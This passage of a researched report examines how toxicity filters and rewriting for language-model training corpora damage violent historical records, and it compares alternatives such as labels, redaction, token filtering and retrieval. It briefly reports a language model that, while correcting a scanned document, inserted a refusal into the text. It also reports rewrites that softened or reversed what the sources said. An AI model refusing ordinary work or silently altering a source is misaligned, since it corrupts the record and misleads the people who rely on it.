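Those scores are excellent, but only 44 of the 2,099 examples came from social media, where investigators would use the detector. If all 23 misses were among those 44, recall on social media would be 48 percent. Harvey and LeBrun themselves warn that the scores depend on a test set that outsiders can't inspect, and that developers can too easily claim high success rates.

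Synthetic pictures seem to work best as a supplement to real ones. *Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes how the research group Forensic Architecture trained classifiers on both to look for a brand of tear gas grenade fired at civilians. The group found that the synthetic pictures made training more effective.

VFRAME was short of images because few photographs of the bomb existed, not because of harm filters. The team trained its detector from scratch, without a general model that someone else had filtered. The workaround was possible because a bomb has a fixed shape that a printer can copy. Executions and the aftermath of massacres have no fixed shape, so a detector for them would depend much more on real footage, which filters could remove.

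### What survivors want

Some survivors would rather not supply that footage or their words. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, the historian Jana Keck describes deep discomfort with using Holocaust victims as training material. The Nazis reduced people to lists and numbers, and an image generator mixes the victims' photographs with millions of unrelated pictures, often without consent. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argues that survivors' deliberate choices about what to say and what to leave out are part of their testimony, and a model that completes their sentences overrides those choices.

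Many survivors recorded interviews decades ago, before anyone could have asked them about AI, so archives now have to decide for them. The USC Shoah Foundation's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids copying or downloading its video interviews without written permission, except as fair use allows. According to WashU Libraries, it and ten other institutions were the founding signatories of the University of Virginia Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026). The statement treats training as closer to giving material away than to letting someone read it, because a model absorbs the material irreversibly and loses the link to its source. Signatories oppose broad commercial training by default. They prefer systems that look up a document when a user asks, because the archive can still withdraw it.

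The commitment is voluntary, began on 3 April 2026 and lasts only 12 months. It also doesn't settle what to do about the dead, whom EU data protection law doesn't cover. A Paris symposium in June 2026 discussed a draft recommendation on testimonies of mass violence. Its programme, *Principles for Ethical Use of Digital Testimonies of Victims and Witnesses* (2026), included sessions on consent and a student project on "posthumous digital dignity". No final text of the recommendation appears to be public.

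A harm filter cannot replace asking survivors for consent. It may delete the account of a survivor who wanted everyone to know exactly what the soldiers did, and keep a calmly worded statement from someone who would have refused. Respecting refusals also removes part of the historical record, and the loss is greatest for small massacres. If the only archive with survivors' accounts declines to share them, and the government that ordered the killings has published its own version, a model may learn only the government's version.

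## What can be done with violent historical text besides keeping or deleting it?

Developers can attach a warning or a source label to a violent text, rewrite it, hide parts of it, or leave it in an archive that a model searches when someone asks a question. Labels and careful rewriting have made small models safer than deletion did. But nobody appears to have tested whether any of these methods preserves a model's knowledge of atrocities.

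The fullest attempt at an alternative for historical text is Toxic Commons, which the French company PleIAs released in 2024. PleIAs had assembled Common Corpus, a collection of text free of copyright restrictions. Its cultural material is mostly 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. The company wanted to train models on this material without teaching the models the slurs and prejudices of the time.

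### Why web classifiers misread old newspapers

The project's paper, *Toxicity of the Commons*, reports a test of a classifier trained on modern web text. The classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1 to a newspaper report about a drunken man who cut his mother's throat. It gave the same score to a Bible passage about what the Israelites may eat, possibly because of the archaic language. A French inscription from a church bell, full of capital letters and garbled accents, scored 0.97.

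Some words have also changed their usual meaning. In one newspaper collection, "bitch", a word on common blocklists, always meant a female dog or other animal.

Scanning adds further errors. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, struggles with faded print and narrow columns. Dell, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *American Stories*, describe a system that they ran on nearly 20 million US newspaper pages. On ten pages that they checked by hand, it got about 5 percent of characters wrong. If errors fell evenly, an eight-letter word such as "lynching" would come through intact only two times in three:

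(1 − 0.051)⁸ = 0.66

The real figure is probably higher, because many of the errors are in punctuation. But a filter can miss a misspelt slur or flag a harmless word that has been garbled.

Older transcriptions also ran neighbouring items together. In one passage that the web classifier rated as highly toxic, advice on managing workers runs into a baking powder advertisement and then a notice about the census. The words "fear, hate and strike" and "army" probably triggered the rating.

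### Five scores from 0 to 3

PleIAs therefore built its own classifier, Celadon. First, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 scored two million passages in nine languages for five kinds of harm. These were bias based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, plus violence and abuse. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively |
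| 1 | Implies a prejudice or hints at violence |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a prejudice, but not aggressively |
| 3 | Promotes hatred or calls for violence |

The researchers then trained Celadon on about 640,000 of the scored passages. Celadon is much smaller than Llama and can score 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes nearly three and a half hours.

On this scale, a factual report of a massacre should score 0 for violence, but Llama and the other models the researchers tried were very sensitive to any description of violent events. Human annotators gave 0 to a newspaper story about a fight in a Washington State grocery store, while Llama gave it 2. Llama gave 3, the score for text that calls for violence, to a passage about police racing to stop white supremacists from bombing Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The paper presents this passage as old newspaper text, but the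 passage mentions social media, so some of the labelled data evidently isn't historical.

The researchers had only about 15 human-scored passages to check Llama's scores against. Celadon then added further errors, giving a higher score to 16 percent of the test passages that Llama had scored 0 for violence.

### From scores to treatments

PleIAs adds up a text's five scores and chooses a treatment:

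| Scores | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Leave the text alone |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in one category and 0 in the rest | Add a written warning |
| Total of 7 or more | Send the text to a language model, which may rewrite it |

Suppose a newspaper report of a massacre scores 3 for violence and 0 for everything else. Its total is only 3, but all of it comes from one category, so the report gets a warning. A report of a lynching scores 3 for violence, 3 for race and 1 for religion. Its total is 7, so it goes to the language model to be rewritten. With a 0 for religion, it would have received a warning instead. If both reports are factual, both should have scored 0 and stayed as they were.

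These thresholds put some kinds of history at much greater risk than others. Scores in two categories can total at most 6, so a text must score in at least three to reach 7. Even a gory account of a tavern murder will rarely do so. Accounts of lynchings, pogroms and genocides are most at risk because they combine violence with race, religion or both.

The thresholds are still fairly lenient because the researchers wanted to preserve historical context and considered over-correction almost as damaging as under-correction. Weights & Biases' later *Toxicity Scorer* uses the same five categories but is stricter, flagging any text that scores 2 in one category or 5 in total. It would flag a crime report that scores 2 for violence and 0 in every other category, which PleIAs' test would let through.

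### What a warning adds

For texts in the middle band, Llama generates a warning in the text's own language, which precedes the text during training. Llama is prompted to give a legal, ethical, philosophical or cultural reason why the content could upset someone, but its output may instead state that the text is harmless.

A platform's warning screen lets viewers decide whether to look, but a model can't make that choice during training, so a warning is useful only if the model learns something about the text from it. In PleIAs' example, a witness in an old newspaper describes the discovery of a newborn child in a yard. The warning is that this may upset some readers, and it doesn't include the date, who the speaker is or why she is giving this account.

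A developer could supply those facts by adding context. The newspaper's name and date would come from the library catalogue, and a historian or a language model would write a short note on who was speaking and what later inquiries found. For a lynching report, the note might say that the newspaper supported the mob and that no court had tried the victim. The original wording would not change. Such notes would take more work than warnings, and a language model could get the facts wrong, so someone would have to check at least a sample.

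### Does rewriting falsify the source?

For the most toxic texts, Llama is prompted to remove the toxicity while staying as close as possible to the original style, tone and content. Llama also lists its edits. The paper prints two results, and both make the method look bad.

The first is a newspaper article about John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress in Virginia who said his opponents had stolen votes. Llama changed this to say they had "mishandled" votes. The House later ruled that Langston had won the seat, so the rewrite softened an accusation that had substance. The original also says, using a slur, that the administration was good at "disposing of" Black politicians in a way that pleased white Republicans. Llama changed this to "addressing the concerns of African American leaders", which nearly reverses the meaning.

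The second article describes how white people in the South left all the manual labour to Black people. Llama replaced "whites" and "blacks" with "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", which turned the article's criticism of a racial order into a description of an ordinary class system.

Neither article should have reached this stage, because the human annotators' scores total 3 for the first, which requires a warning, and 2 for the second, which requires no action.

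A historian can fairly object that a rewritten source is false, because the prejudice is part of what the original records. If the text keeps its old date, the model learns that a 19th-century newspaper wrote "African American leaders" where it had printed a slur. Someone who then asks how such newspapers discussed Black politicians will get an answer that makes the coverage seem much less hostile than it was. Removing all mention of race from a lynching report would also come close to denying that race played a part.

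PleIAs rewrites text mainly because public-domain text is scarce. *Detoxifying the Commons*, the company's announcement of the project, argues that deleting too much could leave too little to train a model, and notes that filters have removed writing by and about marginalised groups. But it also says that only about 1 percent of the data needed rewriting. Deleting that much would hardly have made the corpus too small, so scarcity is a weak reason for rewriting it. Rewriting makes more sense for a text that contains only abuse, although such a text may interest historians for exactly that reason.

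Software can also alter a source before any toxicity check. PleIAs corrects scanning errors with a language model, which can rewrite badly damaged pages. One passage in the Toxic Commons data is a notorious anti-Catholic forgery presented as a Jesuit oath. It breaks off with "I can't fulfill that request", followed by a comment on the text's discriminatory language. A language model, probably the one correcting the scan, had inserted a refusal into the document.

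### What the successors did

PleIAs hoped to show in later work that warnings and rewriting reduce harmful behaviour, but no results appear to be public. The project's download page, *Toxic Commons* (PleIAs, 2024), lists only the original paper, though it shows an update to Celadon in June 2025.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe the finished collection of about two trillion tokens. They say they developed Celadon to filter its public domain texts, but don't report how well warnings or rewriting worked. They trained two small models on the corpus and tested them on grammar, story endings and everyday reasoning, but not on toxicity.

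Other developers have reused the project's data without adopting its treatments. GENCI, a French agency that provides supercomputers for research, counted at least seven European models trained partly on Common Corpus by September 2025. One was Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. Its developers used the Toxic Commons labels to train new classifiers for web pages, then deleted the 5 percent of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores (*Apertus*, 2025). That share is the same however much toxic text a language contains, so if web pages in one language are mostly harmless, the top 5 percent could include many news reports and histories.

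Three projects from 2026 left the historical text alone and put the warning on the finished product:

- *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) offers a large collection of old newspapers with a general notice that some of them contain racism and other offensive or inaccurate material.
- *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on older English text. Its developers promise safety warnings and guardrails for future public releases.
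- *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, the models produced antisemitic newspaper columns, one of them with invented and contradictory population figures. The developers argue that suppressing such output would reduce the models' value for historical research. They released them with terms of use and advise against offering them as a public chatbot without a filter.

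This approach suits specialists, who know what the data contains, but a notice in the documentation does not teach a general-purpose model which statements in the newspapers were propaganda.

### Labels that a model learns

Developers can keep harmful text in the training data but label it, so that a model can learn from it and still be steered away from writing more. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, making up 5 percent of each passage's length, and the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. When the model later wrote an answer, software compared several possible continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker.

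For violent history, the danger is marking the wrong pages. If a classifier marked tribunal judgments as unsafe, the same steering would push the model away from describing the crimes in them.

Labels can also name a source instead of judging it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, a 2025 paper, describes training a model on web pages together with their addresses. It reports that when researchers prompted the model with Wikipedia's address, the model wrote less toxic text than one trained without addresses. A developer could label a post "Myanmar army page, August 2017". The model could then learn both what the army said and who said it, which it couldn't learn from a harm label. The paper's test measured toxicity but didn't check whether the model attributed statements correctly.

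### Rephrasing for teaching

Maini and colleagues also had a language model turn harmful pages into more than 100 billion tokens of teaching material, such as classroom lectures and podcasts. These texts are meant to preserve the facts and explain the harm, so that a model can still learn about events such as the Holocaust. Unlike PleIAs' rewrites, they don't imitate the original.

The paper's main example shows how easily rewriting can remove facts. The original web page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. According to its caption, two of the three Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks a parent about a picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that lynchings happened a long time ago and had to do with racism. The excerpt printed in the paper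 leaves out the place, the year, and the number and race of the victims. The trees are also invented, since the mob hanged the men from a lamp post.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up, says that rephrased passages should explain why a behaviour is unsafe and steer the model towards safer answers. This makes sense for bomb-making instructions, but a caption about a lynching contains no instructions, so rephrasing it may mainly make it vaguer.

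Still, the safety results are the best available for any of these treatments. Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them safety training, and then trained them on harmless mathematics, which often weakens safeguards. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterward.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
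| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rephrased harmful text | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With harm markers as well | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text gave the worst result, which is a strong argument against deleting everything harmful. The rephrased text accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement. Models trained with these treatments scored about as well on general knowledge tests as models trained on ordinary web text, but losing a date or a village's name would barely change those scores.

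### How courts redact

Courts have long had to publish violent facts while protecting some of the people involved. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal text in *Pile of Law* and studied what courts leave out.

US federal courts publish nearly everything, including the names of adult defendants. They remove birth dates, account and identity numbers, and the names of children. A litigant can ask to appear as "Jane Doe", and courts generally agree in cases of alleged sexual assault. German courts go further and omit all identifying information from published judgments. The Yugoslavia tribunal's *Kunarac* judgment identifies rape victims by codes such as FWS-87, but it names the men who raped them and describes the crimes in detail.

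Henderson and colleagues drew several rules for training data from these practices:

- Remove children's names, birth dates, and account and identity numbers in nearly all cases, even if they are already public.
- Treat US court rules as the minimum, and decide about other names from the context.
- As a stopgap, let people ask for the removal of their information.
- Remove deliberate uses of slurs but keep quotations of them, which simple word lists can't do.
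- Be stricter when a quotation fills most of the text that a model can read at once, because the model will then learn it as if nobody were quoting it.

The last rule matters less for newer models, which read much longer passages.

Software can learn some of this judgment. The researchers trained a small model on decisions from a US immigration appeals board, some of which use initials instead of names. Its F1 score was about 80 percent. The model was more likely to recommend a pseudonym when a text mentioned asylum or torture, and less likely when it mentioned a crime the person had committed. A similar rule would suit atrocity records, since it would protect survivors while keeping perpetrators' names in the text.

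Tools from other fields are less suitable because they can remove dates, and a history without dates is of little use. Software designed to remove private health information flagged dates in 99 percent of the veterans' benefits and workers' compensation decisions that researchers ran it on.

Redaction should also leave a visible gap. Common Corpus replaces phone numbers, email addresses and similar details with realistic invented ones, so that models still learn the usual formats. That is harmless in a company report, but in a record of an atrocity a realistic false detail is worse than a blank, because readers can't tell that anything is missing. A blanket redaction rule would erase the names on memorial lists.

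Henderson and colleagues found that toxicity filters can misjudge court records. *Loving v. Virginia*, the 1967 ruling that struck down bans on interracial marriage, quotes the law it overturned. Four filters gave that quotation toxicity scores from 0.52 to 0.94. They gave only 0.26 to 0.54 to a sentence from *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black people whose ancestors had been slaves could not be citizens. A filter could therefore delete the ruling against racism and keep the racist one. Even after this finding, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) listed a toxicity threshold among the filters for its large collection of US court decisions.

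### Hiding single words

Token filtering lets a developer hide a few words and keep the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it on medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They analysed the internal activity of an existing model to label tokens related to medicine, then used these labels to train a small classifier that could mark such tokens throughout the corpus.

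The researchers then handled the marked tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank, so the model never sees them.

Loss masking seems well suited to quotations. When a survivor's testimony quotes a commander's order to "burn the village", a developer could mask only the commander's words. The model would still process the order as context and learn what followed, but it would not be trained to write such orders.

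Such effective removal could also make a classifier's mistakes more damaging. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered one on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. If a classifier marked the facts of a massacre along with the threats, the model could lose most of its knowledge of that history.

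The models trained on filtered data could still recognise medical text and learn to refuse medical questions, but they were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model that had seen little violent text might likewise recognise violence but confuse testimony with incitement. Rathi and Radford caution that toxicity differs from medical knowledge, because the words in toxic text also appear in harmless text. Nobody appears to have tried token filtering on violent historical text.

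### Removable parts of a model

Rathi and Radford also describe gradient routing, a method from other researchers for keeping a type of knowledge in one part of a model. During training, what the model learns from labelled text goes into that part, which the developer can later remove while leaving the rest working. In principle, the method tolerates imperfect labels, because what the model learns from similar unlabelled text can go into the same part.

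A developer could use this to offer investigators and historians a full version of a model, and the public a version without detailed knowledge of violent propaganda. That would resemble sealed storage for removed videos, including the problem of deciding who gets access. The public version might also lose some ordinary history if that knowledge couldn't be fully separated from knowledge of the propaganda.

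### Looking up the source when needed

With retrieval, the violent text doesn't have to be in the training data. An archive stores each document with its date and origin. When a user asks a question, software searches the archive and gives the most relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The user can check the answer against the original, and the archive can correct, restrict or withdraw a document at any time.

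Dell and colleagues suggest using their newspaper collection this way but didn't test it. EleutherAI's filtered model improved when the prompt supplied the missing facts, which is indirect evidence that the approach could work.

Retrieval helps only people who know to ask. A student who has never heard of a massacre won't search for it, and a model trained without any account of it won't bring it up. A search can also miss a village whose name the scanning software misspelt. Dell and colleagues found that illegible text was more common in some places and periods than in others, so some communities' history would be harder to find.

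### How the treatments compare

A trained model can't replace an evidence archive, so the second column of the table refers to the developer's stored copy. The ratings for documentary value and detection are judgments based on how each treatment works, because there are no direct tests.

| Treatment | Evidentiary value of the stored copy | Documentary value | Value for training detectors | Cost | Evidence that it works |
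|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on the dataset | Unchanged | Kept | Kept | Very low | None for model behaviour |
| Warning or added context | Unchanged if the note is separate | Kept; good context increases it | Kept | Low for warnings, higher for checked context | No published test |
| Learned label | Unchanged if the label is separate | Kept, though steering may suppress it | Kept | Low | Good for safety, in small models |
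| Rewriting | Lost | Badly damaged | Mostly lost | High per text | No published test |
| Rephrasing for teaching | Lost | Reduced, as details disappear | Mostly lost | High | Fairly good for safety |
| Redaction | Reduced | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Moderate | Long use in courts; early tests of software |
| Token filtering | Unchanged | Depends on which words the filter hides | Reduced | Fairly low | Strong for medical knowledge |
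| Removable parts | Unchanged | Kept in the full version | Kept in the full version | Uncertain | Untested on violent history |
| Retrieval | Best, if the archive holds the original | Kept | Little, unless developers also train on the archive | Moderate, and continuing | Indirect |

Developers can combine most of these treatments. A lynching report could enter the corpus in its original words, with a label giving the newspaper and date and a note explaining that the paper took the mob's side. Developers could also apply loss masking to the slurs and link to the scanned page in a library. Rewriting the report doesn't fit with these treatments, because the label would then attribute words to the newspaper that it never printed.

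## What do the platform cases imply for a training corpus?

The platform cases are fairly good evidence of which mistakes a training data filter will make, but they offer little help in fixing them. When platforms corrected a wrongful removal, it was usually because somebody had noticed it and complained. Outsiders can rarely tell that a page is missing from a corpus, so a developer would have to protect historical material with a general rule before training begins.

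### What carries over

The meaning of a violent item often depends on facts outside it, such as who posted it and why. Developers have some of these facts, because a crawl records where and when it found each page. The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes a sample record that names the crawl it came from and gives the time of capture, in October 2021, to the second. But developers can easily build a filter that doesn't use such information. Mendu and colleagues gave their classifier, HarmFormer, only the text of each page.

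Errors also fall unevenly across languages, as they did when YouTube's 2017 system wrongly removed videos for being in Arabic. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) warn in *FineWeb2* that one fixed set of filters for every language risks removing the wrong pages. They tested how confident a language classifier should be before a page enters the corpus. Models trained on Arabic or Russian did best with a threshold above 0.8 out of 1. The best threshold for Swahili was about 0.3, which still removed almost 65 percent of the pages, and a threshold of 0.8 would have removed even more. This filter doesn't detect harm, but a toxicity threshold that suits English could be just as unsuitable for Burmese.

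Deleting material still takes less work than judging it. A platform that deletes a newsroom's video may face complaints and bad press, while a developer who loses one good page in a billion faces almost no consequences. Mendu and colleagues estimate that FineWeb has nearly 12 topical pages on hate and violence for each toxic one. A developer who thinks keeping a toxic page does more than 12 times as much harm as losing a topical one would therefore do better to ban the whole subject than to keep it all.

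### What does not carry over

YouTube's removal of Syrian channels left investigators with only the copies somebody had saved, but leaving a page out of a training corpus doesn't delete it from the web.

Developers also have more time than a platform dealing with a video that is already spreading. No law requires them to filter a page within an hour. Many of the pages in a crawl are years old, so courts and journalists may already have established what happened and who posted the first account of it. Developers can also run a filter, look at what it removed, change the rule and run it again before training starts.

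In other ways, filtering a corpus is worse than moderating a platform. EU law now gives news organisations some protection from the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026), such a platform must warn a media provider before removing its content, explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply. The same news organisation gets no warning when a training filter drops ten years of its war reporting. A corpus also has no uploader who can appeal, and most of the corrections in the platform cases came from appeals and complaints.

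The public can't see the loss either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a large developer must list the top 10 percent of the sites it scraped, ranked by how much content they supplied. It must also describe how it removes illegal content, though a narrative account is enough, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A tribunal's judgment isn't illegal, so the developer needn't mention removing it. A small archive may be missing from the list simply because of its size. The Commission also lets developers keep their exact curation methods confidential.

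An exhaustive search in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, a few months after the rule took effect, and none came from a major developer. The EU could not enforce the rule until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A trained model is also hard to correct. A platform can restore a video within seconds of deciding to, but a developer who discovers that a filter removed a tribunal's judgments must train the model further or wait for the next one. Further training can add facts, but in EleutherAI's experiment it only partly made up for the biology that filtering had kept out. Letting the model look up the judgments is a reasonable stopgap, though it helps only users who ask about them.

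### When a crawl holds the last copy

Filtering can destroy a record if the developer's copy is the only one left. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled just under a million web pages that Common Crawl had saved in each year from 2013 to 2023, and found that a quarter no longer worked in October 2023. According to *Pew Research On Link Rot* (2024), most of these had vanished from sites that were otherwise still running.

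The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checks the same sample against the Wayback Machine, its public collection of saved pages. It counts 27 percent of the sample as dead, including 13 percent that the Wayback Machine has saved and 14 percent that it has not. Common Crawl has that 14 percent, because the sample came from there. Among pages from 2013, 38 percent are dead, including 15 percent that the Wayback Machine has saved and 23 percent that it has not.

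So a crawl may hold the last copy of roughly one page in seven. Some of these pages probably survive at a new address or in smaller archives, which the Internet Archive didn't check. But the Wayback Machine has nearly all the dead pages from the last three years of the sample only because the Internet Archive loaded recent Common Crawl data into it. Without that transfer, the one-in-seven share would be higher.

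Nobody appears to have made the same count for pages about atrocities. If they disappear at the average rate, the share of Mendu and colleagues' raw crawl sample that discusses hate or violence gives a rough estimate:

0.14 × 0.012 = 0.0017

That is 1.7 million pages in every billion. The rate for small wartime websites could be much higher, since their owners may have fled, died or run out of money.

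Filtering a corpus made from Common Crawl doesn't change Common Crawl's files, so these pages are safe as long as that organisation keeps them. The risk is greater when a company runs its own crawler, because it may hold the only copy of a survivor's account, judge it toxic and delete it to save space without anyone outside knowing. Before discarding filtered pages, the company could run the same check as the Internet Archive and offer any page that fails both tests to an archive.

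Even the only remaining copy may be incomplete. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) notes that the crawler cut files off at 1 mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and now cuts them off at 5. A page of testimony usually fits within either limit, but a long scanned report often doesn't. A crawl of web pages also can't replace an archive of videos.

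### Why reviewers cannot decide page by page

Meta's newsworthiness allowance depends on a specialist looking at each post. Suppose a developer tried this with a billion pages, of which 3.5 percent discuss hate or violence, as in FineWeb:

1,000,000,000 × 0.035 = 35,000,000 pages

35,000,000 minutes / 60 = about 583,000 hours

583,000 / 2,000 hours a year = about 290 working years

That allows one minute for each page. A wealthy company could hire 290 reviewers for a year, but a minute isn't enough to judge many of the pages that matter most. A tribunal's 100,000-word judgment takes about seven hours to read. The reviewers would also need to know dozens of languages and the history of many wars.

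A billion pages is also a small collection by current standards. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* counts 2.7 billion pages in the April 2024 crawl alone, and Common Crawl had by then released 96 crawls since 2013. Many pages recur across crawls, but each new crawl would still add to the reviewers' work.

An allowance also starts with somebody escalating a post. Meta granted 44 in its latest reported year, after users appealed or staff happened to see the posts. Nobody escalates the pages a training filter removes, so reviewers would have to search for the mistakes themselves. Meta's scaled allowances are a better model because one decision covers many items. In a corpus, one decision could cover a kind of page or a whole website.

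### Writing the rule and choosing the sources

A corpus-wide exception should start with a written test of purpose. Under that test, the filter could keep any page that mainly reports, documents, judges, studies, teaches or commemorates violence, even if the page quotes threats or propaganda in full. The EU's terrorist content regulation has a similar list but omits the documentation of human rights abuses, so a developer should name that purpose explicitly. The rule also needs a default for unclear cases. Keeping such pages with a label is safer for the historical record, and training only on the safest text made models less safe in the experiment by Maini and colleagues.

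Two people should then apply the draft rule independently to a few hundred pages. The specialists who labelled pages for Mendu and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. If the developer's testers score much lower, the rule probably needs rewording, because a classifier can't learn the distinction from labels that conflict.

The exception must cover every filter, since a blocklist or a quality filter can still remove a court judgment that the harm filter would keep. The choice of file format also matters. ROOTS, a multilingual corpus, includes only ordinary web pages from the sites collected for it. It excludes their PDFs, the format in which courts and human rights groups publish many of their longest documents.

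A list of trusted sources, such as tribunals, archives, museums and established human rights groups, comes next. ROOTS is the best precedent. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how a project with more than a thousand participants built it to train the language model BLOOM. The project asked people who knew each language to suggest good sources, rather than starting with the whole web and removing the bad parts. Local research groups held events where participants added sources to a shared catalogue, which reached 252 entries. Sources that the community had chosen and documented supplied 62 percent of the final text.

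The project also collected 614 website names from the catalogue and from participants' suggestions. The developers looked up each name in Common Crawl's index and fetched the pages it had saved, rather than crawling the sites themselves. This gave them text from 539 sites. A developer could do the same with a list of archives, at little cost and without asking small organisations to prepare their data.

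For the remaining 38 percent, taken from a web crawl, native speakers set the filters' thresholds for each language and could see which pages each setting removed. Laurençon and colleagues asked them to write word lists that targeted pornographic spam and avoided general words about sexuality. Following that instruction alone would have kept many of the pages that C4's blocklist deleted. The final settings removed 49 percent of the Bengali pages and 5 percent of the Basque ones. Differences in the amount of spam may explain some of that gap, but it is large enough to deserve an audit.

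Reviewing whole sites takes far less work than reviewing pages. Researchers in Qatar had ten Arabic speakers rate 30,000 websites, using a sample of 20 articles from each. Those sites contained 78 percent of the articles in the researchers' collection. The work took about four months, according to Common Crawl. For ten people, that is a little over three working years in total, compared with 290 for the page-by-page review.

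However, their labels would need to change for violent history. A single label, "discard", covered sites that were pornographic, hateful or not in Arabic. An archive that preserves a militia's propaganda could easily get the same label.

### Sorting the pages and deciding what to do with them

The classifier can then sort pages by purpose, using the source as well as the text. The source matters because even a fairly selective classifier makes mostly mistakes on a site with almost nothing to find. Suppose a museum has 10,000 pages about violence, and ten of them promote it, perhaps because of abusive comments. HarmFormer catches about 44 percent of toxic pages, and in the earlier example it wrongly flagged up to 2.6 percent of topical ones. On the museum's site it would produce:

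Correct flags = 10 × 0.44 = about 4

Wrong flags = 9,990 × 0.026 = about 260

On a trusted site such as the museum's, more than 98 percent of the classifier's flags would be wrong, while on the open web 59 percent are right. A developer could therefore ignore weak flags on trusted sites and have a person check the strong ones. This would be better than exempting those sites, because the developer could still remove abusive comments from the museum's pages.

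After sorting the material, developers should choose how to treat each kind. They can keep court judgments unchanged, label an army's propaganda with the army's name, and remove abuse that has no documentary value. Meta's Llama 3 offers a precedent for separating detection from deletion. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, its developers detected toxic content in the training data without removing it and used the results at a later stage.

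### Keeping what the filters remove

A developer can correct a filter only if the removed pages still exist. Penedo and colleagues released both the finished FineWeb2 corpus of 5 billion documents and an earlier version that was deduplicated but not yet filtered. Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* has a separate folder of removed material for at least one language. Outsiders can therefore study what these filters discarded, which they can't do for the leading commercial models.

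For pages removed from Common Crawl data, a developer may need to store only a log. Each entry would include the page's address, the capture time, its position in the crawl files, a hash, and the filter that removed it. At 300 bytes an entry, a log of a billion pages takes 300 gigabytes, which costs about $6 a month at a cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Storing a full copy of the April 2024 crawl, which is 386 tebibytes before compression, would cost about $8,500 a month at the same price. A company with its own crawler would need to keep the removed pages, but these are usually a small part of the crawl.

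A public folder of removed pages could expose victims or spread propaganda. Developers could instead give access only to approved researchers, as sealed video archives do. Laurençon and colleagues released much of ROOTS this way, to people who agreed to follow the project's ethical charter. Their records also contained enough information to trace each document to its source.

### Auditing the removals

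An audit can be small. The developer draws a random sample of removed pages, and people decide how many are documentary. If p is the share they find and n is the number of pages they check, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, meaning that about 95 of 100 such samples would give a range containing the true share. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. For 1,000 pages it is then:

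1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031

A sample of 1,000 removed pages is enough to estimate the documentary share to within about 3 percentage points, whether the filter removed a million pages or a billion. If two people each spend five minutes on every page, the audit takes about 170 person-hours.

Suppose a filter removes 10 million pages and the audit finds that 20 percent are documentary, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The developer has then lost between 1.75 and 2.25 million documentary pages. To judge how serious this is, the developer must also sample the pages the filter kept and estimate how many documentary pages remain. Losing 2 million of 35 million documentary pages is bad, but losing 2 million of 3 million would leave little of the record.

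A single sample can hide large differences between languages. If only 20 of the 1,000 pages are in Arabic, the margin of error for Arabic can reach 22 points. Each language that matters needs its own sample. Labeling ten samples of 1,000 pages would take about 1,700 hours, less than one working year. Finding people qualified to label pages in Burmese or Zaghawa, a language of Darfur, may be a bigger problem than the time required.

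Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare losses. If the sample contains no documentary pages, the true share could still be about 0.3 percent, or 30,000 of the 10 million. Those pages could include every account of a small massacre. The developer should also test known pages, for example by checking how many of 500 judgments and testimonies pass each filter. Archives could help choose these documents.

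With a searchable index of removed pages, a historian could look up a village by name and see whether the filters had dropped pages that mention it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar index for finding problematic content in FineWeb.

### Publishing the results and hearing challenges

The published results should include the purpose test, the trusted list, the number of pages each filter removed in each language, and the audit's estimates with their margins of error. A total of removals alone, like those platforms publish, is not enough.

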